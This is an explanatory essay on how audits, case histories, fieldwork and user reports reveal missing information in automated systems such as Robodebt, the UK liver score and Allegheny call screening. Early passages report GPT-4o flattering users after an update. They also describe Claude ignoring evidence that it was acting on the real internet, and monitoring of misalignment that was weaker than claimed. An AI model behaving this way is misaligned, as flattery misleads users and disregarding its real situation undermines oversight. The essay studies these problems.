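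OpenAI's offline tests, run on prepared datasets, generally looked good. The company then gave the update to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage patterns with those for the existing version. These users seemed to like the update. Some of the expert testers who had spent time with the model said that it felt slightly off, but they did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but its pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. It released the update on the basis of the favorable test results and user data, despite the testers' unease.

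The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored early use and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as the company wanted. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

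OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its pre-release checks. It said that behavioural problems, such as deception or unreliability, would be grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the user ratings were good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to announce even small changes. The company made these promises a week after the release, before anyone could tell whether they would work.

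Nobody measured sycophancy in the final checks, although it was possible to do so. A tester can submit the same poor business plan many times, presenting it as the user's own half the time and as a stranger's the other half, and compare how often the model praises each. This test requires only the prompts and replies. In Bajaj's terms, the blindness was incidental, and OpenAI could remedy it by writing a test.

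A man without diabetes could have had exactly the same conversation about the fasting plan, so the conversation cannot reveal the man's diabetes unless somebody asks him about it. Some of the harm from the GPT-4o update may be equally hard to see. If the model encouraged someone to leave a job on impulse, the conversation contains the encouragement but not what the person did next, unless they came back and mentioned it.

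A longer trial may have been enough to reveal other effects. In its first account, OpenAI said that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Users who enjoy a week of praise might tire of it after two months, and their ratings would eventually show a change that a small test before release could not detect. Vadlamani and colleagues argue more generally that tests before release can catch some kinds of failure but cannot fully anticipate how a system will behave among real people.

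### Evidence that a company withholds

Outsiders also lack facts that a company chooses not to publish. In August 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a report on the risks from its models. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Researchers at METR, which evaluates AI models, reviewed that part of the report in an internal version that included examples missing from the public one.

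In their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. But examples withheld from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic already had these examples and could show them to the reviewers, whereas OpenAI could not have shown anyone a man's insulin use if he had never mentioned it.

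Readers of a review may still have to trust the reviewers about evidence they cannot see. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the October review, but redacted nothing. About two weeks later, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), in order to keep confidential information from other developers. METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, so readers at least know that evidence was withheld.

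Access is also useful when a model received the relevant fact but acted as if it had not. An assessment Anthropic published in September 2026 found that, in several cybersecurity incidents, Claude had tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was operating on the real internet. Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, with access to transcripts and permission for employees to share confidential information. The investigators can compare the evidence Claude received with what it did.

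## Two case histories: Australian welfare debts and British liver allocation

Investigators can also start from a harm and work back to its cause. The fullest record of such work on an automated system concerns the Australian government program known as Robodebt, which claimed back welfare payments. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, examined the program twice while it was running. A royal commission and an anti-corruption commission examined it after it ended.

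### How the system calculated a debt

In Australia, a person's unemployment benefit for each fortnight depends on what they earned in that fortnight. Claimants report their earnings to Centrelink, the government's welfare service. The tax office normally has only an annual total from each employer, with the dates of employment. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017) describes how the Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, had compared the two sets of figures for years. The comparison produced about 300,000 discrepancies a year, and staff investigated about 20,000 of them. An officer would ask the claimant for payslips and, if necessary, use legal powers to get payroll records from the employer. The department's guidelines allowed officers to average the annual figure only after they had tried every other way to find the actual income.

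In July 2016 the department launched an online system that made averaging routine. The system notified people of a discrepancy and asked them to confirm or correct their income on a website. The department stopped asking employers for records. If somebody didn't reply, or confirmed their annual total without entering each fortnight's pay, the system spread the tax office's figure evenly over the period of employment. The department expected to carry out about 783,000 reviews in 2016–17.

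Suppose a shop assistant earns $26,000 in the first half of the year, at $2,000 a fortnight. She then loses her job, claims benefit for the other 13 fortnights and correctly reports that she is earning nothing. Her employer tells the tax office that she worked there all year, so the system spreads her earnings evenly over 26 fortnights, at $1,000 each. Assume, for simplicity, that the benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. An income of $1,000 would reduce it by $450. She received the full $500 in 13 fortnights, so the system calculates a debt of 13 × $450 = $5,850, although she owes nothing. In its first months the system would also have added a 10% recovery fee if she did not respond.

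Suppose a man works for the same shop all year. For 13 fortnights he earns $1,600 a fortnight, claims the full benefit and reports no earnings. For the rest of the year he earns $400 a fortnight and claims nothing. His total for the year is again $26,000, so his record is identical to hers and the system calculates the same debt of $5,850. He was entitled to no benefit on $1,600 a fortnight, so he actually owes 13 × $500 = $6,500. The calculated debt is far too high for her and slightly too low for him because it omits when the money was earned, which is lost when an employer reports one total for the year.

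Correct dates of employment would have protected the shop assistant, but they would not protect a casual worker whose hours vary within one long job, or a student who works for two weeks in each holiday. Glenn notes that an employer may report the student's holiday jobs as one continuous period.

The system had fields for fortnightly income, but people had to realise they needed to fill them in, and to find the figures. The reviews went back to the 2010–11 financial year, and the department's website had at first told people to keep their employment records for only six months.

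### The Ombudsman's 2017 report

The Ombudsman's office received 241 complaints about the system's debts between November 2016 and January 2017. Richard Glenn, then the acting Ombudsman, opened an investigation. His staff looked into individual complaints, met community groups and department officials, and examined internal documents and the business rules that set out how the system turned income into a debt. They had much better access than most external auditors.

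Glenn was satisfied that the debts were "accurate, based on the information which is available to DHS" (the Department of Human Services) when it made each decision. The shop assistant's debt is accurate in the same sense, because the rules produce $5,850 from a wrong employment period and no reply. This check compares the system's output with the system's own information, so it could reveal a mistake in the arithmetic or in a rule, but not a difference between the recorded income and what somebody earned each fortnight.

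The report acknowledges that difference. It warns that incomplete information may affect the amount of a debt, and it quotes the department's own guideline that averaging over 12 months gives a wrong result for someone who worked only part of the year. It also describes people this happened to. One of them, Ms H, received a debt notice for $5,874.53 because the tax office's data showed her working for a business throughout 2010–11, when she had left in November 2010. After months of phone calls and uploaded documents, the department reduced her debt to zero.

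Centrelink had phoned that employer in December 2010, confirmed the date she left and put a note in her file. The department therefore had the date missing from the debt calculation, but neither the system nor the first officer who reassessed her case used it.

Glenn lists five people whose debts fell after a reassessment, from the system's total of $16,211 to $1,210, a reduction of 93%. These people had complained, so their debts were probably more inflated than most, but their cases show that averaging could produce large errors.

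Glenn was also reassured that about 20% of people turned out to have no debt once they had explained the discrepancy, a similar share to that under the old manual process. He objected to critics who called this an error rate. He was right that it wasn't one, but it was also poor evidence that the debts were correct, because it counted only people who gave an explanation. In a 2015 pilot, 40% of people contacted the department after the first letter. If someone didn't respond, the system averaged their income, and any error in the resulting debt could not appear in the 20%.

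The investigators did ask about errors in general, and the department told them it had never modelled how many debts would be too high or too low. Glenn concluded that it therefore could not say how many debts were wrong or by how much, and suggested that it test a sizeable sample, including people who had not replied. He also made eight formal recommendations, including that letters explain averaging and warn that it might be less accurate for people with irregular incomes.

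The department had paused the system in January 2017 to improve it, and resumed using it after the report. Two years later, in *Centrelink's Automated Debt Raising and Recovery System*, the next Ombudsman, Manthorpe (2019), reported that the share of debts the department reduced or cancelled after people contacted it had fallen from about 16% to 8%. He took this as evidence of improvement. The measure again left out people who never made contact. Manthorpe also found that the letters still did not explain averaging clearly enough to meet the 2017 recommendation.

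The scheme ended soon after September 2019, when the government's chief legal adviser, the Solicitor-General, found that aspects of the averaging did not comply with social security law. The government later cancelled every demand that relied on averaging. By then it had wrongfully recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, according to The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*.

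### The Royal Commission's criticism

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, found that the scheme had been flawed from the outset and that its results were frequently inaccurate. In passages that The Canberra Times quotes, it also found that the Ombudsman's 2017 report had given the scheme "a veneer of legitimacy" and had done "more harm than good", because supporters could use it to deflect criticism. Groves (2025), a legal scholar, notes that the commission heavily criticised both of the Ombudsman's inquiries, and that a class action in the Federal Court eventually brought the scheme down.

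The commission mainly criticized how Glenn handled the question of legality. It counted at least seven reasons for him to doubt that the department could lawfully use averages in this way, including that his own staff were unconvinced by the legal advice they had received. A draft of his report had mentioned the issue, but the published version did not. The commission said he should have seriously considered getting outside advice, or at least recommended that the department do so. Glenn told the commission that he couldn't clearly determine whether the practice was lawful, so he chose not to comment on it.

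### Whether officials misled the Ombudsman

Another explanation is that officials kept the Ombudsman from learning the truth. The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which published its findings in March 2026. Its report, *Operation Myrtleford*, found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at the Department of Social Services, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading, or attempting to mislead, the Ombudsman during the 2017 investigation. Her department set welfare policy, and the Department of Human Services carried it out.

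The policy department's lawyers had advised in 2014 that using averaged income this way was inconsistent with the law. The Ombudsman's office asked for the department's legal advice in February 2017, and the commission found that Wilson left the 2014 advice out of the first response. The office asked again and received the 2014 advice on 1 March, along with newer advice that supported averaging as a last resort. An accompanying explanation said the scheme had changed since 2014 and the old advice concerned a different proposal. The commission found that Wilson approved this explanation knowing it was misleading.

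Wilson argued that the explanation reflected her department's collective understanding and that she had little time to check it. The commission rejected both arguments. It made its findings on the balance of probabilities, but did not refer her to prosecutors because there was too little admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. It found no corrupt conduct by four of the six people. The remaining official had misled colleagues in 2015 as they prepared the proposal for Cabinet, a separate matter from the Ombudsman's investigation.

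The report also quotes emails that Department of Human Services officials wrote when the Ombudsman's office sent an outline of its own report for comment. One official saw "a great opportunity to effectively co-write the report" by supplying wording that the investigators could paste in. Another wanted to remove problem areas, particularly the sections on accuracy and fairness. The Ombudsman's published report still has a section on accuracy, so the emails are better evidence of the officials' intentions than of their influence on the report.

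### How much the missing income data explains

The deception only partly explains why the report didn't address the law. By March 2017 the Ombudsman's office had the 2014 advice, and its staff still had doubts after reading the false account of how the scheme had changed. An honest reply would have made such a report harder to publish, but Glenn still made the decision to leave out the law.

The missing income data explains even less of that silence, because whether the law allowed the department to use averages was a question about the statute that could be answered without payslips. Glenn's own report states that entitlement depended on income in each fortnight and that tax data normally gave only an annual figure.

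The data does explain why nobody knew how many debts were wrong. However long an investigator studied the business rules and the tax office's figures, they could not have told the shop assistant from the man who hid his earnings. But Glenn knew which fact was missing, had seen individual debts reversed once it was supplied, and knew that employers and banks often still had it on record. Checking payroll records for a few hundred debts would have given an estimate of how many were wrong, with only ordinary sampling error.

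The omitted variable therefore explains why debts were wrong and why the number of wrong debts was uncertain, but it explains only a small part of the Ombudsman's failure to stop the scheme. The Ombudsman failed mainly because it chose to judge accuracy against the department's own information and did not resolve the legal question. Misleading answers from officials made that question easier to avoid.

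Some of the Royal Commission's 57 recommendations address these causes. It proposed legally requiring departments to assist the Ombudsman, and keeping a log of the Ombudsman's communications with any department under investigation. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the government has since implemented the recommendations on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman. The Royal Commission also proposed a body to audit automated decisions, and the release of business rules and algorithms for independent experts to examine. Releasing the rules would help outsiders who have no access at all, but Glenn's staff had already examined the rules and found them sound. The audit body would also need facts from outside the department.

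### The British liver transplant score

Robodebt lacked an input, whereas the program that ranks British patients for a liver transplant has an omission in the outcome it predicts. Since 2018 a national scheme has offered many livers from deceased donors according to a Transplant Benefit Score. When a liver becomes available, the program predicts how long each waiting patient would live with it and how long without a transplant. The difference is the patient's score, and the highest scorer normally gets the first offer. But the program counts only the first five years, so neither prediction can exceed 1,825 days.

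Suppose a woman of 30 would live for two years without a transplant and 40 years with one, while a man of 62 would live for eight months without one and 15 years with one. The transplant would give her 38 more years and him a little over 14. But within the five-year limit, she gains three years and he gains four years and four months, so he ranks above her.

That order may be defensible, because he will die sooner and she has more time to wait for another liver, but it then reflects urgency more than benefit. Arvind Narayanan, Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor and Solon Barocas make this point in their 2024 essay *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* Most people who receive a liver survive for five years, so predicted survival with a transplant is nearly the same for everyone, and the ranking depends mainly on how soon each patient would die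 without one.

Attia and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK*. They calculated scores using the records of 1,808 patients assessed at the Scottish transplant unit in Edinburgh. The table gives the median for each age group.

| | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
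| Predicted survival with a transplant, up to five years | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

Almost all of the gap in scores comes from the first row. In the second row, the groups differ by only 26 days because the five-year limit removes most of the advantage that younger patients would otherwise have.

The limit may not be the only fault. The two age groups were equally ill by the usual measures of liver disease, yet the program predicted that without a transplant the younger patients would live more than three times as long as the older ones. Attia and colleagues suggest that biases in the waiting-list data may have distorted these predictions. That would be an ordinary prediction error, which counting more years after the transplant would not correct.

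The scheme's early monitoring measured other outcomes. Allen, Taylor and colleagues (2024) report in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that in the scheme's first two years, fewer patients died on the waiting list and patients survived longer after joining it. These benefits are real and are the main defence of the scheme. The evidence for them comes from the national transplant registry rather than the program's own predictions. But two years of monitoring cannot record what happens in a patient's sixth year, and an overall fall in deaths does not show which patients are waiting longer.

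The registry records age, so anyone with access to it could have compared offers to younger and older patients. In Bajaj's terms, the blindness to that shift was incidental. The years of life beyond the limit are harder to measure, because somebody would have to follow patients for decades or estimate their later survival from people who had transplants long ago.

Patients and doctors raised the problem publicly before the 2024 studies appeared. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, a 2023 letter to *The Lancet* by Attia and colleagues, questioned the program's results and called for more transparency. Later that year the *Financial Times* reported that a 31-year-old patient had discovered by accident that an algorithm was ranking her. A liver specialist in Birmingham told the newspaper that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority,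 however ill they were. The Edinburgh figures support only the weaker claim that many younger patients had to be much sicker than older ones before an offer became likely.

Lengthening the five-year limit would not settle who should get a liver. If the program counted every year of life, it might rank a much younger patient who could safely wait above a man of 62 who has months to live. Somebody has to decide how to weigh urgency against years gained, and setting the limit at five years implicitly made part of that decision.

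### What case histories leave unknown

Case histories like these can show that a failure happened and how, down to one woman's leaving date in a forgotten note, but they are poor evidence of how often such failures happen. Both cases became public because people noticed a problem and kept complaining, and the Dutch student-grant scheme came to light in a similar way. If nobody had noticed, there would be no case history. Audits that find a missing variable before it does much harm are also unlikely to lead to a royal commission.

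Even for Robodebt alone, these figures are not enough to calculate an error rate. The 241 complaints are few compared with the 126,571 people who received debt notices from the system in 2016, but many people with wrong debts may have paid without complaining. The 381,000 people from whom the government recovered money are too broad a group, because they include people who really had been overpaid but whose debts were still calculated by unlawful averaging. Finding the rate would have required choosing debts at random and obtaining the fortnightly pay behind each one. With complete records, a sample of 400 would have been enough to estimate the share of wrong debts to within about five percentage points.

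## Fieldwork with staff and affected people

Case histories usually begin after somebody has complained, but researchers can also visit the places where people use a system and watch it at work before any scandal. Unlike group statistics or counterfactual tests, such fieldwork doesn't require the observer to know beforehand which variable is missing. At the clinic with the unreliable bus, someone who sat beside the receptionist for a few days might well hear a caller say that the bus had not come, a fact that no file contains.

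### How researchers observe a system in use

Researchers sit with staff as they work, interview them, and follow individual cases from one desk to the next. They also look for workarounds, the unofficial steps that staff add when the official procedure doesn't fit. Suppose the receptionist has started giving late appointments to patients from one village because they tend to miss the early ones. She may not have thought this worth reporting, but it suggests that the program lacks something. Her workaround would also make the problem harder to find in the records, because those patients would start keeping their appointments.

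Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, describe contextual inquiry, in which the researcher acts like an apprentice learning a trade. At a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, they watched staff take calls, search databases and write reports. They asked staff to think aloud while making a decision, but asked nothing while a caller was on the line. They then checked their understanding in a longer interview at the end. People tend to skip the routine parts when they describe their job from memory, so it helps to ask while they are doing it.

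### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness if the damage isn't caught early. Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for some 4.5 million people with diabetes, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist elsewhere, which could take up to ten weeks. A Google program detected signs of diabetic eye disease with more than 90% accuracy and could, in principle, give a result in under ten minutes.

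Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses who used the program at 11 Thai clinics. The visits took place over eight months (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*).

Google had trained the program on high-quality scans and set it to reject poor ones. The nurses were scanning dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, and the program rejected more than a fifth of their images. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses sometimes believed that a rejected scan showed no disease, and some spent time retaking or editing images to get them accepted. Slow internet connections caused further delays. One nurse said patients had been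 waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours.

An auditor with the program's logs could have counted the rejected images, but rejecting a blurred image is cautious and looks correct in a log. The harm depends on whether the patient needed the extra trip and how much of a burden it was, and the program had no information about the burden. Suppose the program rejects the images of 20 patients out of 100 and grades 76 of the other 80 correctly. Its accuracy on the images it grades is 95%. If only two of the 20 have the disease, the other 18 make a needless trip that doesn't affect the accuracy figure.

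A larger study of the system in Thailand, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, analysed 7,651 patients and found 94.7% accuracy in detecting sight-threatening disease. It found that 31.5% of patients received a referral, but this figure combines people who had the disease or poor eyesight with people whose images the program could not grade. The two studies measured different things, so they can both be right.

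In response to the observations, the team asked eye specialists to review each ungradable image alongside the patient's medical records before deciding on a referral. Beede says this reduced unnecessary travel, missed work and anxiety, but gives no figures. Beede worked for Google, which developed the system, so this was not an external audit.

### Five imaging tools at an American hospital

The Thai fieldwork found conditions that the program's builders had not allowed for. Fieldwork can also show that the labels used to score a system leave out something experts rely on. For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021) spent 11 months in the radiology department of a large American hospital while it decided whether to adopt five imaging tools. They followed 23 managers, most of them practising radiologists, through 31 evaluation meetings and conducted 22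 interviews.

The managers began with the developers' published scores. For four of the tools, the main measure was the probability that the tool ranks a randomly chosen abnormal case above a randomly chosen normal one. For the brain tumour tool, it was how closely the tool's outline of a tumour matched an expert's. Both measures have a maximum of 1.

| Tool | Published score | What the managers came to doubt | Outcome |
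|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age from a hand X-ray | 0.99 | Experts used several standards and often disagreed | Explored further |
| Sorting urgent chest X-rays | 0.85 to 0.97 | Labels rested on variable expert opinion | Explored further |
| Outlining brain tumours | 0.79 to 0.91 | No agreed standard for a tumour's edge | Explored further |
| Finding cancer in mammograms | 0.93 | Expert readers had not seen earlier images | Unclear |
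| Classifying lumps on breast ultrasound | 0.88 | The tool used two cropped images and no clinical facts | Unclear |

The hospital then tried the tools on its own cases, and all five did worse than the managers had expected. One manager called the brain tumour tool's outlines "atrocious". To find out why, the managers compared the tools' way of reaching an answer with their own.

Radiologists normally compare a mammogram with the patient's earlier ones, and they consider it malpractice not to. The experts who read images for the mammogram tool's developers saw only the current one, so that people and software would be compared on the same information. Lebovitz and colleagues describe these readings as the source of the tool's labels, but elsewhere list its labels as biopsy results. If the labels did come from biopsies, the missing images mainly affected the developers' claim that the tool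 beat radiologists by 0.11, because those radiologists had worked without the earlier mammograms they normally use.

The hospital's trials had a similar weakness, because the labels for most of them came from one or two of its own experts. So when a tool and a radiologist disagreed, the trial did not show which was wrong. The managers went ahead with the chest tool anyway, because it only changed the order in which doctors read the X-rays. A false alarm would do little harm as long as the tool did not miss urgent cases.

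The meetings and interviews showed which information the labels and inputs lacked, while the trials alone would have shown only that the tools fell short of expectations. This evidence comes from one hospital in 2019, and the tools are now old.

### Call screening in Allegheny County

Staff at the Allegheny hotline decide which reports of child abuse or neglect the county should investigate. Since August 2016 they have had a risk score from 1 to 20, which a program calculates from public records such as earlier child-welfare cases and criminal history. The version in use until November 2018 predicted whether each child would enter foster care within two years if the county investigated, and whether someone would report the child again within two years if it did not. Staff saw the highest score for any child in the report. If the foster-care score was 18 or more, they needed a supervisor's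 approval not to investigate.

Kawakami and colleagues spent about 37.5 hours at the office, where they interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors. They watched the screeners take 32 calls, seven of which led to a recommendation using the score, and watched two supervisors make 14 decisions. The staff relied on details of a family's situation that the model did not capture. They also knew that the score predicted something different from what they had to decide, since a child can need help today without being likely to enter foster care.

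In GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), one worker said that someone's prison term from ten years ago had nothing to do with the present. Public records include the prison term but may not show how that person lives now.

For a time, a software fault caused the program to read some of its inputs as zero and display incorrect scores, which made it possible to check whether staff noticed the errors. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and studied 11,802 reports from before and after the program's introduction. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff chose to investigate almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. After those investigations, the county offered services to more than half of the families whose scores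 had been too low, and to 15% of the rest.

The staff were therefore not just following the score on the screen. But this is weak evidence that they knew something missing from the records, because they could open the same databases and see the correct entries. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider this access a key reason for the result, and note that the staff had learned to make these decisions before the score existed.

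### The effect on racial disparity

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues combined the county's data with observation and interviews in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022). They compared the decisions staff made using the score with those the score alone would have produced, and reported that staff had reduced the gap between Black and White children's investigation rates from 20 percentage points to 9. After the county sent them better data, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues repeated the calculations in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (2022). The first three rows below give the new results, and the last row follows from their count of children with foster-care scores of 18 or more.

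| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the score existed | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff, with the score | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Score alone, investigating at 15 or more | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Score alone, investigating only at a foster-care score of 18 or more | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |

The score-only policy in the third row is hypothetical, since the county has always left the decision to staff. Under that policy, the county would have investigated 58% of all the children, more than staff did. The size of the gap depends partly on the cutoff, but the last row shows that a much stricter cutoff would still have produced a larger gap than the staff's decisions did.

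A smaller gap does not by itself mean better decisions, because children in one group may be at greater risk. The evidence on accuracy is inconclusive. In the first analysis, the score alone was right for 51.0% of children, and staff who had the score were right for 46.5%. With the new data, the figures were 48.4% and 50.4% respectively, and Stapleton and colleagues withdrew any conclusion about which was more accurate. These figures also measure staff against the outcomes the program predicts, which staff were not trying to predict.

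### ExpertTest

Staff may say they have information the program lacks, and be wrong about whether it helps. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a statistical test for this, called ExpertTest. For each case, the test requires the recorded inputs X, the expert's decision D and the eventual outcome Y. If the expert has no useful information beyond X, then among cases with the same X, the decision is unrelated to the outcome (D and Y are independent given X).

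Suppose two patients arrive at an emergency room with internal bleeding and identical entries on the form. The doctor admits one and sends the other home. Both decisions are right, because the first needs urgent treatment and the second recovers without any. A doctor who was guessing would be just as likely to have swapped the decisions and got both wrong. One such pair could be luck, but over many pairs a guessing doctor would get only about half right.

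The test therefore has four steps:

1. Pair up cases whose recorded inputs are identical, or as close as possible.
2. In each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the expert's two decisions, and count the errors across all the pairs.
3. Repeat this many times, for example 1,000.
4. Calculate how often the shuffled decisions had as few errors as the real ones. If this happened very rarely, the expert probably used information that is not in X.

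Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three American hospitals with acute bleeding in the gut. The form held the nine inputs of the Glasgow-Blatchford score, the bleeding score mentioned earlier. An outcome counted as bad if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to return within 30 days.

They formed 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs. Swapping the doctors' decisions would have increased the errors in 42 pairs, reduced them in two, and made no difference in the other 956. If the doctors had been guessing, increases and reductions would have been equally likely, and the chance of two or fewer reductions among the 44 pairs where swapping made a difference would have been about one in 18 billion.

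Even so, the doctors were less accurate overall than a simple rule based on the score. They admitted 86% of patients, although only about 42% had a bad outcome, and their decisions were right 55% of the time. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right 60% of the time, and would have included 98% of the patients who had bad outcomes, compared with the doctors' 99%. An auditor who compared only overall accuracy might conclude that the doctors had nothing to add.

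The test does not show what the doctors knew. Alur and colleagues suggest they knew which patients took blood-thinning medicines, which make severe bleeding more likely. The score has no input for these medicines, and a patient who has rarely seen a doctor may have no record of taking them. Finding out would require asking the doctors or watching them question patients.

The test also has practical limits. With only 100 pairs, five swaps increased the errors and one reduced them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Identical pairs also become rare when a form has many inputs. An auditor can instead group patients whom a chosen class of models cannot distinguish, as Alur and colleagues later did.

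Another difficulty arises when the decision affects the outcome. A patient who is sent home cannot have an urgent procedure in hospital that day, which could make admission look like a good prediction. Alur and colleagues reduce this problem by counting patients who had to return, and they note that a different specialist usually decided on the procedure.

### When staff knowledge may be prejudice

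A call screener who says she can hear trouble in a caller's voice may be right, or she may be reacting to an accent. An interviewer who writes down her explanation can't tell which. Cheng and colleagues cite a study of Kentucky bail hearings by Albright, who found that judges' departures from a program's recommendations made the racial gap larger than it would have been under the recommendations alone, and larger than it had been before the program existed.

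*Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment, compared child protection workers with and without access to a risk score. Access reduced racial disparity in investigations of low-risk children. The paper suggests the score may have led workers to compare low-scoring Black children with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype.

This is compatible with the Allegheny results because the comparisons differ. The experiment compared staff with and without a score, while the Allegheny analysis compared staff who had a score with the score alone. In both, staff with a score produced the smaller disparity. But in Allegheny the gap barely changed after the score was introduced, so the smaller disparity there was mostly due to how staff were already making decisions. GroupLens also does not establish whether staff reduced the disparity intentionally.

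The best way to address the worry about prejudice is to check staff claims against results, as ExpertTest does. But if the people who decide those results share the prejudice, it will look like expertise. Suppose screeners and foster-care officials both distrust families from one neighbourhood, which the form does not record. Screeners would investigate those families more often, and officials would remove their children more often. The screeners' decisions would then predict removals among families with identical forms, even if the children were no less safe than others. This is less of a concern for an outcome that depends less on anyone's judgment, such as death within 30 days.

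### What a short visit can miss

Thirteen staff in one office are a small sample. One good example is enough to show that a variable exists, but a small sample makes observers less likely to come across one. Suppose a missing fact matters in 5% of calls and an observer recognises it whenever it comes up. The chance of hearing it at least once in 32 calls is 1 − 0.95³², or 81%. If it matters in 1% of calls, the chance is 28%. A fortnight in which observers hear no missing facts is therefore poor evidence that there are none.

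The results also depend on what the observer notices and on how people behave while being watched. Checking interpretations with staff helps, as does having several researchers read the same notes, which Lebovitz and colleagues did. It is harder to correct for the fact that only some organisations let observers in. Kawakami and colleagues praise Allegheny County for giving researchers access, which they say public agencies rarely do, but an agency that welcomes scrutiny may be better run than one that refuses it.

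Most of these researchers watched or interviewed staff, who may not know what the people they make decisions about know. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) points to research arguing that the child welfare system itself puts families at risk through heavy surveillance and arbitrary decisions. Call screeners are badly placed to observe this. Brown and colleagues instead held workshops with affected communities. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, participants' comfort with such programs depended partly on their general distrust of the child welfare system, which no improvement to a score would remove.

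An observer who talks to everyone on site can still miss people who are not there. At the clinic, patients whose bus did not come are not in the waiting room. The observer would have to telephone or visit them, unless the clinic had a complaint channel and they used it.

Fieldwork also cannot estimate how common a problem is or how much harm it does. An observer who hears three patients mention the bus doesn't know whether the bus is a problem for 2% of patients or 20%, or how many missed appointments better service would prevent. Measuring that would require a random sample of patients, including those who missed their appointments.

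Existing notes are sometimes a cheaper source of information than further fieldwork. A summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes how Saxena, Moon and colleagues used computers to analyse child-welfare caseworkers' notes, which contain details of families' circumstances that administrative data lack. Once fieldwork has identified a missing fact, an auditor could search thousands of such notes for it. But caseworkers write down only what seems important at the time, so a count of the notes that mention the fact would probably understate how many families it affects.

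## Reports from users and affected people

The person harmed often knows the fact that the system lacks. An observer at the clinic would not meet the patients whose bus never came, but those patients could report it themselves. A tenant knows that he owes money to an unlicensed lender, and the shop assistant with the false welfare debt knows when she left her job.

People can report what they know by complaining to the organisation that runs the system, appealing against its decision or writing to an ombudsman, as many Australians did about Robodebt. Lawyers and journalists hear from many people with similar problems and may notice what they have in common, which is how the Dutch student-grant case began. Public databases collect accounts of harm, researchers recruit users to look for faults, and some laws require companies to report serious incidents. A lawyer may listen to the whole story,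 including reasons that an online form's menu may omit.

### A patient, two dogs and an opioid score

Many American doctors and pharmacists use NarxCare, a program that searches state registries of prescriptions for controlled drugs and gives each patient several risk scores. It looks for signs of "doctor shopping", such as getting drugs from many prescribers and pharmacies.

WIRED's *The Pain Was Unbearable. So Why Did Doctors Turn Her Away?* (2021) describes the case of Kathryn, a 32-year-old student in Michigan with endometriosis, a painful disease of the tissue around the womb. In July 2020 a hospital stopped her opioid painkillers on her fourth day there, and a member of staff mentioned the high scores in her chart. About two weeks later her gynaecologist dropped her as a patient, citing a NarxCare report. Kathryn, who had never heard of NarxCare, searched online, found other pain patients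 discussing it, and eventually found a likely explanation. Vets had prescribed opioids, benzodiazepines and barbiturates for her two rescue dogs under her name. In the registry, she would have appeared to be collecting large doses of many drugs from many doctors.

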